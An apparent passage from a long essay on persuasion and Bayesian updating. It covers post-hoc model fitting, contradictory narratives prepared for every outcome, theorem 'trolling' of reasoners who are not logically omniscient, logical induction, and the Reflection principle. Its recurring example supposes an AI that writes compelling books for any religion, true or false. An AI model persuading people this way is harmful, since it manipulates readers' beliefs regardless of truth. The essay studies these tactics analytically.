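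Suppose a listener's prior for a claim is 20% and her own model gave the data a probability of 25%. The arguer says that the data were certain if the claim is true and had a 6.25% chance if it is false. His model also gives the data a probability of 25% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25), so it fits well enough for her to accept it, and her credence in the claim rises to 0.2/0.25, or 80%. If her own model had given the data a probability of 80%, he would have to concede that they had a 75% chance even if the claim is false, and he could raise her credence only to 25%.

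The formula is related to the p/q limit, under which a coherent listener can expect to move from probability p to probability q at most p/q of the time. Any model under which the data move her from p to q must therefore give those data a probability of at most p/q. If she already found the data unsurprising, such a model looks worse to her than her current one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who thinks an investment fund has a 20% chance of being good and will invest if that rises to 50%. He believes good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad funds in 25%, so he gives a year of high returns a probability of 35%. Seeing one raises his credence that the fund is good to 43%. If his broker claims that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do, the probability of high returns under her model is only 20%, and Pat rejects it as too good to be true.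 She does better to say that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them in nearly 19% of years. That model fits the returns as well as his own and raises his credence to 57%, so he invests.

Listeners are therefore most open to persuasion about whatever they explain badly. If Pat's model had given the fund's results a probability of 7%, the broker could have made him certain that the fund was good. More data can make this worse, because any model of a random process gives a tiny probability to the exact details of a long record. Suppose a listener has a 1% credence in Zoroastrianism and watches someone toss a fair coin seven times. Her model gives the resulting sequence a probability of 1/128, or 0.78%. An arguer then says that Ahura Mazda would have ensured exactly this sequence, and that it could not have happened without him. Given her 1% credence, the arguer's model gives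 the sequence a probability of 1%. That is a better fit than hers, so by the rule she becomes certain of Zoroastrianism.

Few real people would consider such a model, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam call it unrealistic to assume that listeners will entertain every possible one. They also distinguish data that are open to interpretation from data that are not. When enough data are open to interpretation, an arguer can lead a listener who would entertain any model to any conclusion that the listener's other evidence doesn't rule out. Enough data that are closed to interpretation prevent the arguer from leading that listener to any false conclusion.

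### Why her average credence can now shift

Pat's broker can prepare for low returns as well. Pat's own model gave them a probability of 65%, so she can raise his credence to as much as 0.2/0.65, or 31%, after a bad year:

| Last year's returns | Probability on Pat's model | Credence on his own model | Highest credence the broker can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 43% | 57% |
| Low | 65% | 8% | 31% |
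| Average | | 20% | 40% |

Pat's average credence stays at 20% if he uses his own model, as conservation of expected evidence requires. With the broker's help it doubles to 40%, and everyone can predict that it will. Each possible result adds the prior, 20 percentage points, to the average, so the broker could triple it if there were three possible results and none of the limits exceeded 100%.

The theorem assumes that a listener's probabilities for the possible results, given the claim, add up to 1. After a good year, the broker says a good fund was certain to have high returns. After a bad year, she would have said it was certain to have low ones. Those probabilities add up to 2, but Pat hears only one of the two models, and each is coherent on its own. He breaks the theorem's assumption by choosing how to interpret the result after seeing it. He judges the model by how well it fits the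 result and ignores that the broker, who wants his money, chose it for that fit.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this picture of the listener by noting that people often can't produce models themselves, just as an audience can judge a joke without being able to write one. The computation needed to search for interpretations, which Wojtowicz studied, may be part of the reason. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add that scientists, too, struggle to correct for hypotheses that somebody devised after looking at the data.

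Averaging the two models instead of choosing one protects the listener only sometimes. Suppose again that she starts at 20%, and that her own model treats the data as equally probable whether or not the claim is true. When she averages, she gives both models equal weight before considering how well each fits the data. If her model gave the data a probability of 0.25, averaging lowers the most the arguer can raise her belief to from 80% to 56%. If it gave them 0.8, averaging increases that maximum from 25% to 36%, because she gives some weight to a model she would otherwise have rejected.

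### Models prepared for every outcome

Pat's broker waits for the results before she speaks. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that an arguer who doesn't know what the listener will see can do much the same by offering several models in advance. The paper's main example is a politician who, before an election, tells voters that the system is fair and also spreads a theory that it is rigged.

Suppose the official result is correct 99% of the time under the first model and wrong 99% of the time under the second. A voter who starts out 70% confident that the politician is the rightful winner finds the first model more plausible if he is declared the winner, since she expected him to win, and the second more plausible if he is declared the loser. Either way, she ends up 99.6% confident that he is the rightful winner. A voter who starts at 30% favors the second model if he is declared the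 winner and the first if he is declared the loser, and ends at 0.4% either way. The two voters' beliefs are therefore certain to move further apart after the election, even though they have the same information and the same models.

Preparing models in advance has its own limit. With two possible outcomes, a model that gives the first a probability of F₁ must give the second 1 − F₁. The model meant for the second outcome has to beat that, so the two fits must add up to at least 1. Since a model that raises a credence from p to q has a fit of at most p/q, the arguer can raise it to q₁ after one outcome and q₂ after the other only if

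p/q₁ + p/q₂ ≥ 1.

The arguer could bring a listener who starts at 20% to 40% in both cases, or to 80% in one and 27% in the other. If she starts at 50%, he can bring her to any belief. Aina proves that more outcomes give the arguer more freedom. A listener who starts at 20% is fully persuadable when there are at least five outcomes. If the arguer can make her believe in one extra outcome that never occurs, he can persuade her of anything, whatever her prior.

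All this works only if the listener doesn't mind hearing contradictory models from one source. Aina suggests that different members of a party could supply them, which would make the contradiction harder to notice.

### Narratives about causes

*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) defines a narrative as a causal model of how an action leads to its consequences. In the paper, people choose the combination of narrative and policy that gives them the most hope. A narrative may mislead them even if it is based on real correlations.

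Suppose half of all teenagers are depressed, half have parents who ban social media, and the bans have no effect on depression. Without a ban, 80% of depressed teenagers are heavy users of social media, compared with 40% of the others. With a ban, 40% of depressed teenagers are heavy users and none of the others are. A campaigner tells parents that bans reduce heavy use and that heavy use causes depression. The parents can confirm that 75% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 33% of other teenagers, and that a ban cuts heavy use from 60% to 20%. If they combine these figures as the campaigner's story suggests, they will expect a ban to reduce the rate of depression from 58% to 42%.

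Their average forecast is still 50%, which is correct. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* that average forecasts are guaranteed to be right exactly when the causal model directly links any two variables that it treats as causes of the same variable. The campaigner's chain meets this condition because nothing in it has two causes. So an arguer can badly mislead people about what an action will do without shifting their average belief.

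The parents would see through the campaigner's narrative if they compared households with and without bans, since the rate of depression is 50% in both. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were remarkably good at spotting and discarding causal models that the data contradict. Parents who never see the two rates side by side are therefore the least likely to reject his narrative.

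### Rival interpretations

Competition between opposing arguers can help a listener much less when they offer interpretations than when they disclose facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider two arguers who try to push a listener in opposite directions when she is open to any interpretation. If one proposes an interpretation that changes her belief, the other can beat it with one that fits the data better and moves her less. They end up at an interpretation under which the data were certain to occur whatever the truth. No other interpretation can fit better, and this one leaves her with her prior belief. A juror who hears skilled lawyers on both sides would therefore decide as if the ambiguous evidence didn't exist, although facts that allow only one reading would still count.

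An honest adviser has a related problem, because the truth often fits a noisy record poorly. If the adviser truthfully tells the investor that one success rate governed all five startups, an arguer free to use any model could still persuade her that the sixth has a 99% chance of success. An adviser who cared only about leaving her with the correct estimate of 57% could do better with a false model that gives the same estimate but makes the record 29 times as probable. The arguer could then raise her estimate to at most 76%.

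### An experiment with investors and advisers

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people choose interpretations by how well they fit the data. An investor and an adviser both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success was constant under each one. The adviser sent the investor a year for the change and a chance of success under each chief executive. The investor then estimated the current chance of success and earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind of adviser she had.

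One record the researchers discuss has failures in years 1, 4 and 9 and successes in the rest. In the best-fitting model, the chance of success changes after year 4 and is now 5/6. An adviser who wants a high estimate can keep that date and claim the current chance is 95%. One who wants a low estimate can move the change to the end of year 8, praise the old chief executive, and claim 30%. The record is a little over half as probable under each of these models as under the best-fitting one, so an investor has little reason to prefer one adviser's model to the other's.

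In Barron and Fries's experiment, advisers moved investors in the direction they were paid to, even when both sides knew that the adviser had seen only the public record. A fully strategic investor would learn nothing from such an adviser. The advisers also adjusted the date and the old chief executive's record to support their claims, and investors were less likely to believe a model when the researchers had made its fit worse. In one treatment, investors saw the true process next to an adviser's model and had to say which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's model 49% of the time. None of the three changes the researchers made to the setting brought the average investor closer to the truth.

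The 49% is about what investors would have scored by tossing a coin, so it shows that they couldn't recognise the truth, not that they preferred the adviser's version. With ten data points and three adjustable numbers, the truth was hard to identify. Listening to advisers wasn't foolish either, since some earned more for accuracy and the record is hard to read. People also sometimes take motives into account. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2024) found that participants moved further towards an adviser's view if the adviser was paid a flat fee than if the adviser earned commission.

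### Penalising a model that was made to fit

An obvious defence is to demand more of a model when the person proposing it has something to gain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam analyse a sceptical listener who multiplies the fit of any such model by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is a half, the most the arguer can achieve in the first example falls from 80% to 40%. In the second example, the listener's own model gave the data a probability of 0.8. Even a perfect fit from the arguer now scores only 0.5, so she rejects any model he proposes, including a true one.

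A penalty for complexity is more discriminating, though measuring fit by averaging over the prior already includes one. After two failures, a model with a separate unknown success rate for each startup has a fit of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for a model with a single unknown rate. The penalty doesn't guard against an arguer who looks at the data first and then fills in the numbers himself, as the advisers did.

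A coherent listener would base the penalty on the number of other models the arguer could have proposed. Seven tosses have 128 possible sequences, and whichever one came up, he could have said that Ahura Mazda was sure to produce it. If she had spread her credence equally over those 128 models before the tosses, her probability for the observed sequence, given Zoroastrianism, would have been 1/128, the same as for a fair coin, so she stays at 1%. With a real arguer, she has to guess how many models he had available and how plausible she would have found each one beforehand.

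With new data she doesn't have to guess, because the arguer couldn't have fitted his model to results that didn't exist yet. In *Good to Great* (2001), the business writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' returns up to the time he wrote were 8 times as probable if the companies had made a leap as if their average return had never changed. Over nearly twenty further years the same companies did slightly worse than the market, and on the longer record a leap is 25% less probable than no change. Collins replied to critics that good habits are still valid if a company later drops them, just as diet and exercise still work even if some people give them up. The book was among the five best-selling business books of 2016–2017.

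## Arguments for a listener who has not worked out every consequence

A mathematical proof can be an excellent reason to change your mind, even though it adds no new facts. In that respect it is like an entrepreneur's reinterpretation of his record for an investor. Suppose a listener wonders whether 8,633 is prime. She has checked that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, and about 41% of numbers of this size that pass those checks are prime, so she is 41% confident that it is. A friend then points out that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Her confidence should drop to zero, even though this follows from rules of multiplication she has known since school.

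### Logical omniscience

A listener who has not worked out every consequence of her beliefs cannot fully obey the probability axioms. The axioms require that if A implies B, then P(A) is no higher than P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A listener who obeys the axioms must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

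The axioms describe a logically omniscient reasoner, who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she learns nothing from an argument that adds no facts. This is why a commenter in the library thread said an ideal Bayesian would have considered every argument in the book before opening it.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed weaker requirements for real reasoners. One proposal of this kind lets P(A) exceed P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B, but it doesn't tell her what her probabilities should be before she finds the proof. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the usual Dutch book argument for the axioms also demands too much. A bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit just by knowing a logical fact that his customer doesn't. For example, someone who knew that 8,633 isn't prime could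 have charged our listener 41 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is.

Logical omniscience also makes it hard to explain how a new theory can gain support from facts that everyone already knew. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When general relativity explained the shift, physicists counted this as strong evidence for relativity. But if a physicist's credence in an observation E is already 1, then P(H|E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H, so E can't raise the credence of any hypothesis. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience would help with it. A natural explanation is that physicists' credence in relativity rose because they learned a logical fact, that relativity implies the shift.

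So an argument can rightly move a listener who already has all the facts. But the limits on how far an arguer can expect to move her were proved for coherent listeners. A listener who isn't logically omniscient might hope to keep those limits by giving each mathematical sentence a probability, as she would any other claim, and updating by Bayes' rule whenever someone shows her a theorem.

### Moving a credence with theorems

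Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, showed that an arguer can push such a listener's credence up or down at will by choosing which theorems to show her, which he calls trolling. The simplest version of the proof, mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that can be proved from these axioms, a refutable sentence is one whose negation can be proved from them, and some sentences are neither.

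The proof assumes that a program can calculate the listener's probability for any sentence, that her probabilities respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that she gives no theorem a probability of zero. She doesn't have to know what follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Let x be any sentence she considers neither certain nor impossible.

The arguer first needs a theorem t that she thinks is at most 50% likely if x is true. There must be one, because otherwise she would give every theorem a probability above 50%, given x, and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. A program could then calculate this probability for any sentence and label the sentence "theorem" if the probability was above 50% and "refutable" otherwise. It would label every theorem and every refutable sentence correctly. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may give either label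 to sentences that are neither.

He then shows her the sentence "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one. It tells her only that x can't be true while t is false. Suppose her credence in x is 50% and she thinks t is 50% likely if x is true:

| Possibility | Before | After she learns "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 25% | 33.3% |
| x true, t false | 25% | 0% |
| x false | 50% | 66.7% |

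Her credence in x falls from 50% to 33.3%, so the odds of x halve. In general, "x implies t" is certain to hold if x is false and has probability P(t|x) if x is true. Its likelihood ratio for x against not-x is therefore P(t|x), which is at most 1/2.

Her new credences satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones, so there is another theorem he can use in the same way. After ten such steps, the odds of x are at most 1 to 1,024 and her credence in x is below 0.1%. To raise it, he finds a theorem that she thinks is at most 50% likely if x is false, and shows her that "not-x" implies it. This at least doubles the odds of x. By alternating the two methods forever, he can keep her credence from settling, although everything he tells her is true.

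The method also works on many sentences that someone will later prove or refute. He could make her 99.9% confident of a sentence that somebody else refutes the next day.

The troll misleads the listener by telling her only half of what he knows, that x implies t. If he also showed her that "not-x" implies t, she could infer t itself. If she had thought t equally likely whether or not x was true, her credence in x would return to 50%. Real mathematicians may react similarly to surprising consequences. The axiom of choice is an assumption about infinite collections that most mathematicians accept. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that somebody who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. An arguer who listed the strange consequences of accepting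 the axiom but not those of rejecting it would be using the troll's method.

### Why the theorem does not contradict conservation of expected evidence

The listener in the table still expects her credence in x to stay the same on average. Before the arguer showed her "x implies t", she thought there was a 25% chance that it was false, and learning that it was false would have made her certain of x. Her average posterior was therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

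But the arguer shows only theorems, so he would never have shown her that "x implies t" was false. She updates as if he had picked the sentence first and then checked whether it was a theorem. This is the same mistake as treating a reporter who announces only heads as if he had chosen in advance which coin flips to announce.

The p/q limit does not protect her, for the same reason. After the ten steps, her credence is 0.1%, and she should think there is at most about a 0.1% chance that it will ever reach 99.9%. The arguer can raise it that far in twenty more steps.

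One might expect the listener to be safe if she learned to predict the arguer. If she is 99% sure of t given x, learning that x implies t lowers the odds of x by only 1%. A participant in an early discussion of the theorem suggested that a listener who expected more evidence against x wouldn't need to change her beliefs when it arrived, unless it was surprisingly strong.

Demski showed that prediction of this kind isn't enough. Imagine a less clever arguer who doesn't search for theorems that the listener finds improbable. He goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed and predictable order, and shows her that x implies each one. After n theorems, he has multiplied the odds of x by

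P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ | x).

This product can stay above some positive number forever only if she gives a positive probability to x and all the theorems being true together. But then a program that picked sentences at random according to her credences would have a positive chance of generating a consistent theory that includes all the theorems and settles every other sentence of arithmetic. Logicians have proved that no randomized program has such a chance. So the product must shrink to zero, and so must the odds of x.

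This happens even if she gets better at predicting the next theorem. Suppose that, given x and the theorems so far, she gives the first theorem a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. She gives the 999th theorem a probability of 99.9%, but the product of all 999 probabilities is 1/1,000. To protect her credence in x, she would have to approach certainty much faster, and no computable set of credences can do that for all the theorems of arithmetic.

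"You can't beat a troll by predicting it," Demski concluded. The listener may have much more computing power than the arguer and still lose. She can protect herself by proving the theorems before he shows them to her, because she won't update on something she already knows. This works only if his choices don't determine which theorems she works on. But the order of her own proofs might then mislead her in the same way, which worried Demski more than hostile arguers did.

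### Eisenstat's prior

In these proofs, the listener updates on the theorem she sees. Updating on the fact that the theorem is provable doesn't help, because Demski showed that an arguer can still troll her. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, in which she updates on the fact that the theorem was the nth sentence she saw.

Eisenstat starts with a fixed probability distribution over sentences, μ, that gives every sentence a positive probability. The listener imagines a source that draws sentences from μ one after another, forever. If a draw contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", the source discards it and draws again. Her credence in x is the probability that x will ever appear in the sequence. When somebody shows her a sentence, she treats it as the next draw.

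As long as the sentences so far haven't settled x, the next draw could be x itself, with a probability of at least μ(x). It could also be "not-x", with a probability of at least μ(not-x). Her credence in x therefore always satisfies

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not-x).

If μ gives x and "not-x" 1% each, no arguer can push the listener's credence in x below 1% or above 99% without proving or disproving x, whatever order he presents his theorems in.

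A small example shows how this prior weakens the trick. Take x, ten other sentences and the negations of all eleven, suppose the source is equally likely to draw any of these, and ignore every other sentence. The listener's credence in x starts at 50%. The arguer then shows her that x implies each of the ten. The source must now draw x before it draws "not-x" or the negation of any of the ten, since each of those would rule x out, so her credence in x falls to about 9%. If she had updated in the ordinary way and treated the ten sentences as independent coin tosses, it would have fallen below 0.1%. The arguer could lower the 9% further with more implications, but the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so the other sentences don't have enough total probability to push x below its minimum.

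Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Their final values depend only on which sentences she eventually sees, so an arguer who chooses a bad order can delay the convergence but can't change those values. If she eventually sees every theorem of a theory, her final credences are fully coherent with that theory.

This protection is weak for most sentences. Because the probabilities in μ add up to 1, at most 1,000 sentences can have a probability of 0.1% or more. An arguer may be able to push the listener's credence in any other sentence below 0.1%. One commenter noted that the listener could choose a finite set of important sentences to protect, but found this unnatural in arithmetic, where infinitely many sentences can seem essentially alike.

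The prior also protects the listener by fixing an assumption about how the arguer selects sentences, which she never revises. After he has shown her a hundred theorems that count against x, she still expects the next sentence to be a random draw from μ. A commenter compared her to someone who watches another person reveal only blue blocks from a mixed collection and never starts to expect a blue one. Another commenter called this way of avoiding trolling "a bit cheaty". Her model of the arguer is wrong, and it protects her by limiting how much she can learn from anything he shows her. But it also prevents her from correcting for filtered evidence in the usual way, because she can't learn how he chooses what to show her.

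### The difficulty of modelling an honest speaker

An obvious improvement would be to let her consider many possible selection rules and learn which one the speaker uses. In 2020, Demski presented an argument, labelled "theorem/conjecture", that a Bayesian listener can't do this while keeping some other properties that seem modest. She can't have all of these at once:

- Rich hypotheses. She gives some probability to every computable rule by which the speaker might produce statements.
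- Belief in honesty. She is certain of a sentence if she supposes that the speaker claims it.
- Minimal consistency. Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- Computable beliefs. A program can calculate her credence in any sentence.

Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of arithmetic and will eventually state every one. One of the listener's hypotheses is that he is following exactly this rule. Rival hypotheses that predict something else will fail sooner or later, so after a finite number of statements her credence in this hypothesis will be above 50%. The hypothesis implies that he will eventually state every theorem, so for each theorem she must be more than 50% confident that he will state it. Because she believes he is honest, she must also be more than 50% confident that the theorem is true.

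Minimal consistency requires her to give every refutable sentence a credence below 50%. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating her credences, which is the impossible task from the trolling proof. So she must give up at least one of the four properties. Eisenstat's prior gives up rich hypotheses and keeps the other three.

A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be confident that the speaker was listing the theorems while she herself was mistaken about what the theorems were. She might then think there was only a 1% chance that he would claim a particular theorem he hadn't stated yet. Demski replied that the hypothesis specifies everything the speaker will say, so if she gives it a probability above 50%, she can't give a lower probability to anything it implies.

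The same commenter then objected that honesty and filtering had little to do with the result. The commenter argued that the trouble comes from requiring the listener to know now everything that an endless process will ever produce, and that a limited listener can't have a perfect model of a speaker whose thinking may require more computation than her own. Demski answered that each of his assumptions allows her to have an exact model of the speaker among her hypotheses. The difficulty is that Bayesian probability doesn't distinguish between everything a hypothesis implies and the implications she has worked out. However, he agreed that people who knew the work on logical uncertainty might find the result less surprising, and that it might be better to present it as a limit on how much richer one could make Eisenstat's prior.

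Another participant thought the problem came from combining two beliefs. A listener can believe that a speaker is always honest, or she can believe an exact account of what he will say, but she can't always believe both. The participant thought that whether she can believe the account without being able to work out what it predicts depends on what it means to believe something. If believing a claim means acting in the best way given that it is true, she can't believe the account without using all its consequences.

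The objection about computation seems right about where the difficulty comes from. But the difficulty still matters for filtered evidence, because a listener can correct exactly for selection only if she can calculate what the arguer would otherwise have shown, and the library's reader can't do this for the AI.

Weakening the assumption of honesty also has a drawback. The usual treatment of filtered evidence assumes that the speaker's reports are true. One participant compared the problem to using a calculator. The belief that its answers are correct seems very simple, and people hold it without being able to do the sums themselves. But a Bayesian with limited computing power can't fully represent that belief, because a strict Bayesian who held it would already have every answer.

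A LessWrong user suggested partisan news as a more practical example. Suppose two camps each have some reliable sources and some unreliable ones. A reader who believes one camp's account of the world will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's sources not credible. She may then have two self-supporting sets of beliefs, and it is hard to calculate when she should switch from one to the other. The user claimed that keeping rational opinions under these conditions is computationally intractable and sometimes impossible.

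Other users were not convinced. One asked for a mathematical definition of the problem and a proof. Another said that the conclusion wouldn't be interesting if it followed merely from exact updating being intractable in general. The most practical reply was that a reader can compare news reports with the text of a law or a court's ruling. This gives her evidence that neither camp selected, although it takes time and she can't do it for every story.

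### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues had already described a reasoner in 2016 that treats its credences as market prices. It revises them so that nobody can make unlimited money from its mistakes, rather than updating a fixed prior on each theorem by Bayes' rule.

Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 30% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Every day, a process of deduction may publish more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are programs that read the history of prices and place orders. Each trader's running time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

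A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can still win some money.

The rules must also set a value for shares in sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on this work, points out that if shares paid out only when someone found a proof, their prices would measure the probability that a sentence is provable. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved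 so far.

For example, suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining combination of truth values. The trader has gained at least $5, although neither A nor B will ever be proved.

To find suitable prices, the algorithm uses the same idea as the forecasting method of Vovk and his colleagues, and requires every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. It combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

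An arguer can't troll a logical inductor forever. Suppose he repeatedly chose theorems that pushed the price of x below 40 cents and then above 60. A trader that bought a share below 40 cents and sold it above 60 would gain more than 20 cents each time, so its gains would grow without limit. No trader can make unlimited gains against a logical inductor, so the price of x must settle, whatever computable process supplies the theorems.

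The price can't settle at zero unless x is refutable. If it kept falling towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but could collect any number of shares, each worth $1 if x were true. For the same reason, the price can't settle at $1 unless x is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, its final price stays further from zero and $1 when the sentence has a short description. This resembles the limits in Eisenstat's prior, but it restricts only the long-run price, not the price on any particular day.

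Logical inductors also obey a version of conservation of expected evidence. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences, one for each day, then on day n the inductor's credence in the nth sentence approximately equals the credence it expects to have in that sentence on a chosen later day. The error shrinks to zero as n grows. So a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking as well as by observing can learn not to expect its credences to rise or fall on average.

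A logical inductor can also learn from an arguer's record. Suppose that every day a fast program makes a new mathematical claim and argues for it, and that 60% of the claims are eventually proved and the rest disproved. If no efficient method can use the arguments to tell which claims are true, the inductor's credence in each new claim approaches 60%, however compelling the argument looks. If the arguments for true claims differed usably from those for false ones, a trader could profit from the difference until the inductor's prices reflected it.

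If all the claims are theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a probability near 1 on the day the program outputs it, perhaps long before anyone can prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims, which often came without proofs, after checking enough of the earlier ones.

This is close to what a listener facing a very capable arguer would want, but it needs a long record of claims that someone eventually settles. No theorem can settle whether Ahura Mazda exists, and the library's reader has only one book in front of him. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions deserve more thought. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the proofs give only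 loose limits on how long that may take.

"Logical Induction" also proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Every price could be set to zero on the 23rd day, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2, and the sequence would still satisfy the definition. An arguer could therefore make a logical inductor believe almost anything for a day without violating the definition. A person who reads one book and then has to decide whether to pray may have to do so before such an error is corrected.

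## Whether expecting to be convinced is a reason to believe now

The library's reader can foresee his error. Suppose the dice have picked the Zoroastrian book. He is now 1% confident in Zoroastrianism, but he is 99% sure that he will be 99% confident in it by the last page. If he already knows what he is going to believe, it may seem odd not to believe it now. After all, if you were sure that tomorrow's X-ray would convince you that your wrist was broken, you would already think it was broken.

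### The Reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general principle of this kind in 1984 and named it Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it in terms of P₀, your credence now, and P₁, your credence at some later time:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Reflection requires that, supposing you will later give A a credence of r, you give it a credence of r now. So your present credence should equal the average of the later credences you expect. Conservation of expected evidence is similar, but it covers only changes that come from updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, while Reflection covers changes from any cause. Under Reflection, the reader should have a credence of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, before he opens the book.

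Van Fraassen argued for Reflection with a Dutch book. Suppose the reader thinks Zoroastrianism has a 1% chance of being true even if he ends up 99% confident in it. Before he starts reading, a bookmaker pays him 1 cent for a ticket that obliges him to pay $1 if Zoroastrianism is true. They agree to cancel the sale unless he converts. If he converts, the bookmaker sells him an identical ticket for 99 cents. The two tickets cancel out, leaving the bookmaker 98 cents ahead. The bookmaker also makes a side bet at the start to cover the 1% chance that the reader doesn't convert. He pays the reader 0.98 cents if the reader converts and collects 97.02 cents if he doesn't. The reader considers each bet fair when he makes it, but he loses 97.02 cents whatever happens.

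Yet if he follows Reflection, he has to believe, absurdly, that fair dice almost always pick the true religion. Before he throws them, he can predict that he will become 99% sure of whichever religion they pick. By Reflection, whichever one he becomes 99% sure of is 99% likely to be true.

### Later selves you shouldn't trust

Briggs collects other counterexamples. In one by David Christensen (1991), you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. This is no reason to think you can fly. In another, by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Your later credence that you had it tonight will therefore be 10%. If you followed Reflection, you would be only 10% confident that you are having spaghetti tonight, even while eating it.

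Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) takes the original principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of opinion in general, which would exclude changes caused by drugs or Sirens. *Diachronic Dutch Books* says that many of the counterexamples in Briggs's list need adjusting before they work, but agrees that a person can violate Reflection without being incoherent.

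An obvious repair is to defer only to a later self you trust. As Briggs reports, Adam Elga suggested in 2007 that you should do so if you trust both your future memory and your future judgement. Briggs makes this exact. You must obey Reflection if you are certain that you will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever you take as evidence will be true. If you aren't certain, you should correct for the error you expect:

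P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how far you expect r to exceed the credence your evidence will support, judged by your present standards. Briggs calls this rule Distorted Reflection. It follows from the probability axioms, so the difficult part is estimating D.

In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that Persi the magician knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he reports, even if he is guessing. A guess would be right half the time, so he has a 95% chance of being right overall, and D is 5 percentage points. Supposing that he will make you certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 95%.

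In the library example, D accounts for nearly all of the shift in credence. The AI argues almost as well for false religions as for true ones, so a compelling book supports a credence of only about 1.04%, as in the earlier example. A reader who ends at 99% will have overshot by almost 98 percentage points. His credence should therefore still be 1% when he opens the book, and even supposing it will convince him, he should go no higher than 1.04%.

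The bookmaker is guaranteed a profit because the reader will pay 99 cents for the last ticket, a purchase he already considers a mistake. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence. The reader suspects, correctly, that he will fail to update properly. Christensen gave a more radical answer, that your credences at different times need not agree any more than two people's do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could reason or plan without some consistency over time.

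If you trust the process that will change your mind, expecting the change is a reason to believe now. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, provided she expects true evidence that isn't misleading and expects to handle it properly. If she is 90% sure that her credence will fall to 1%, and thinks it will otherwise rise to 99%, her credence should be 10.8% today.

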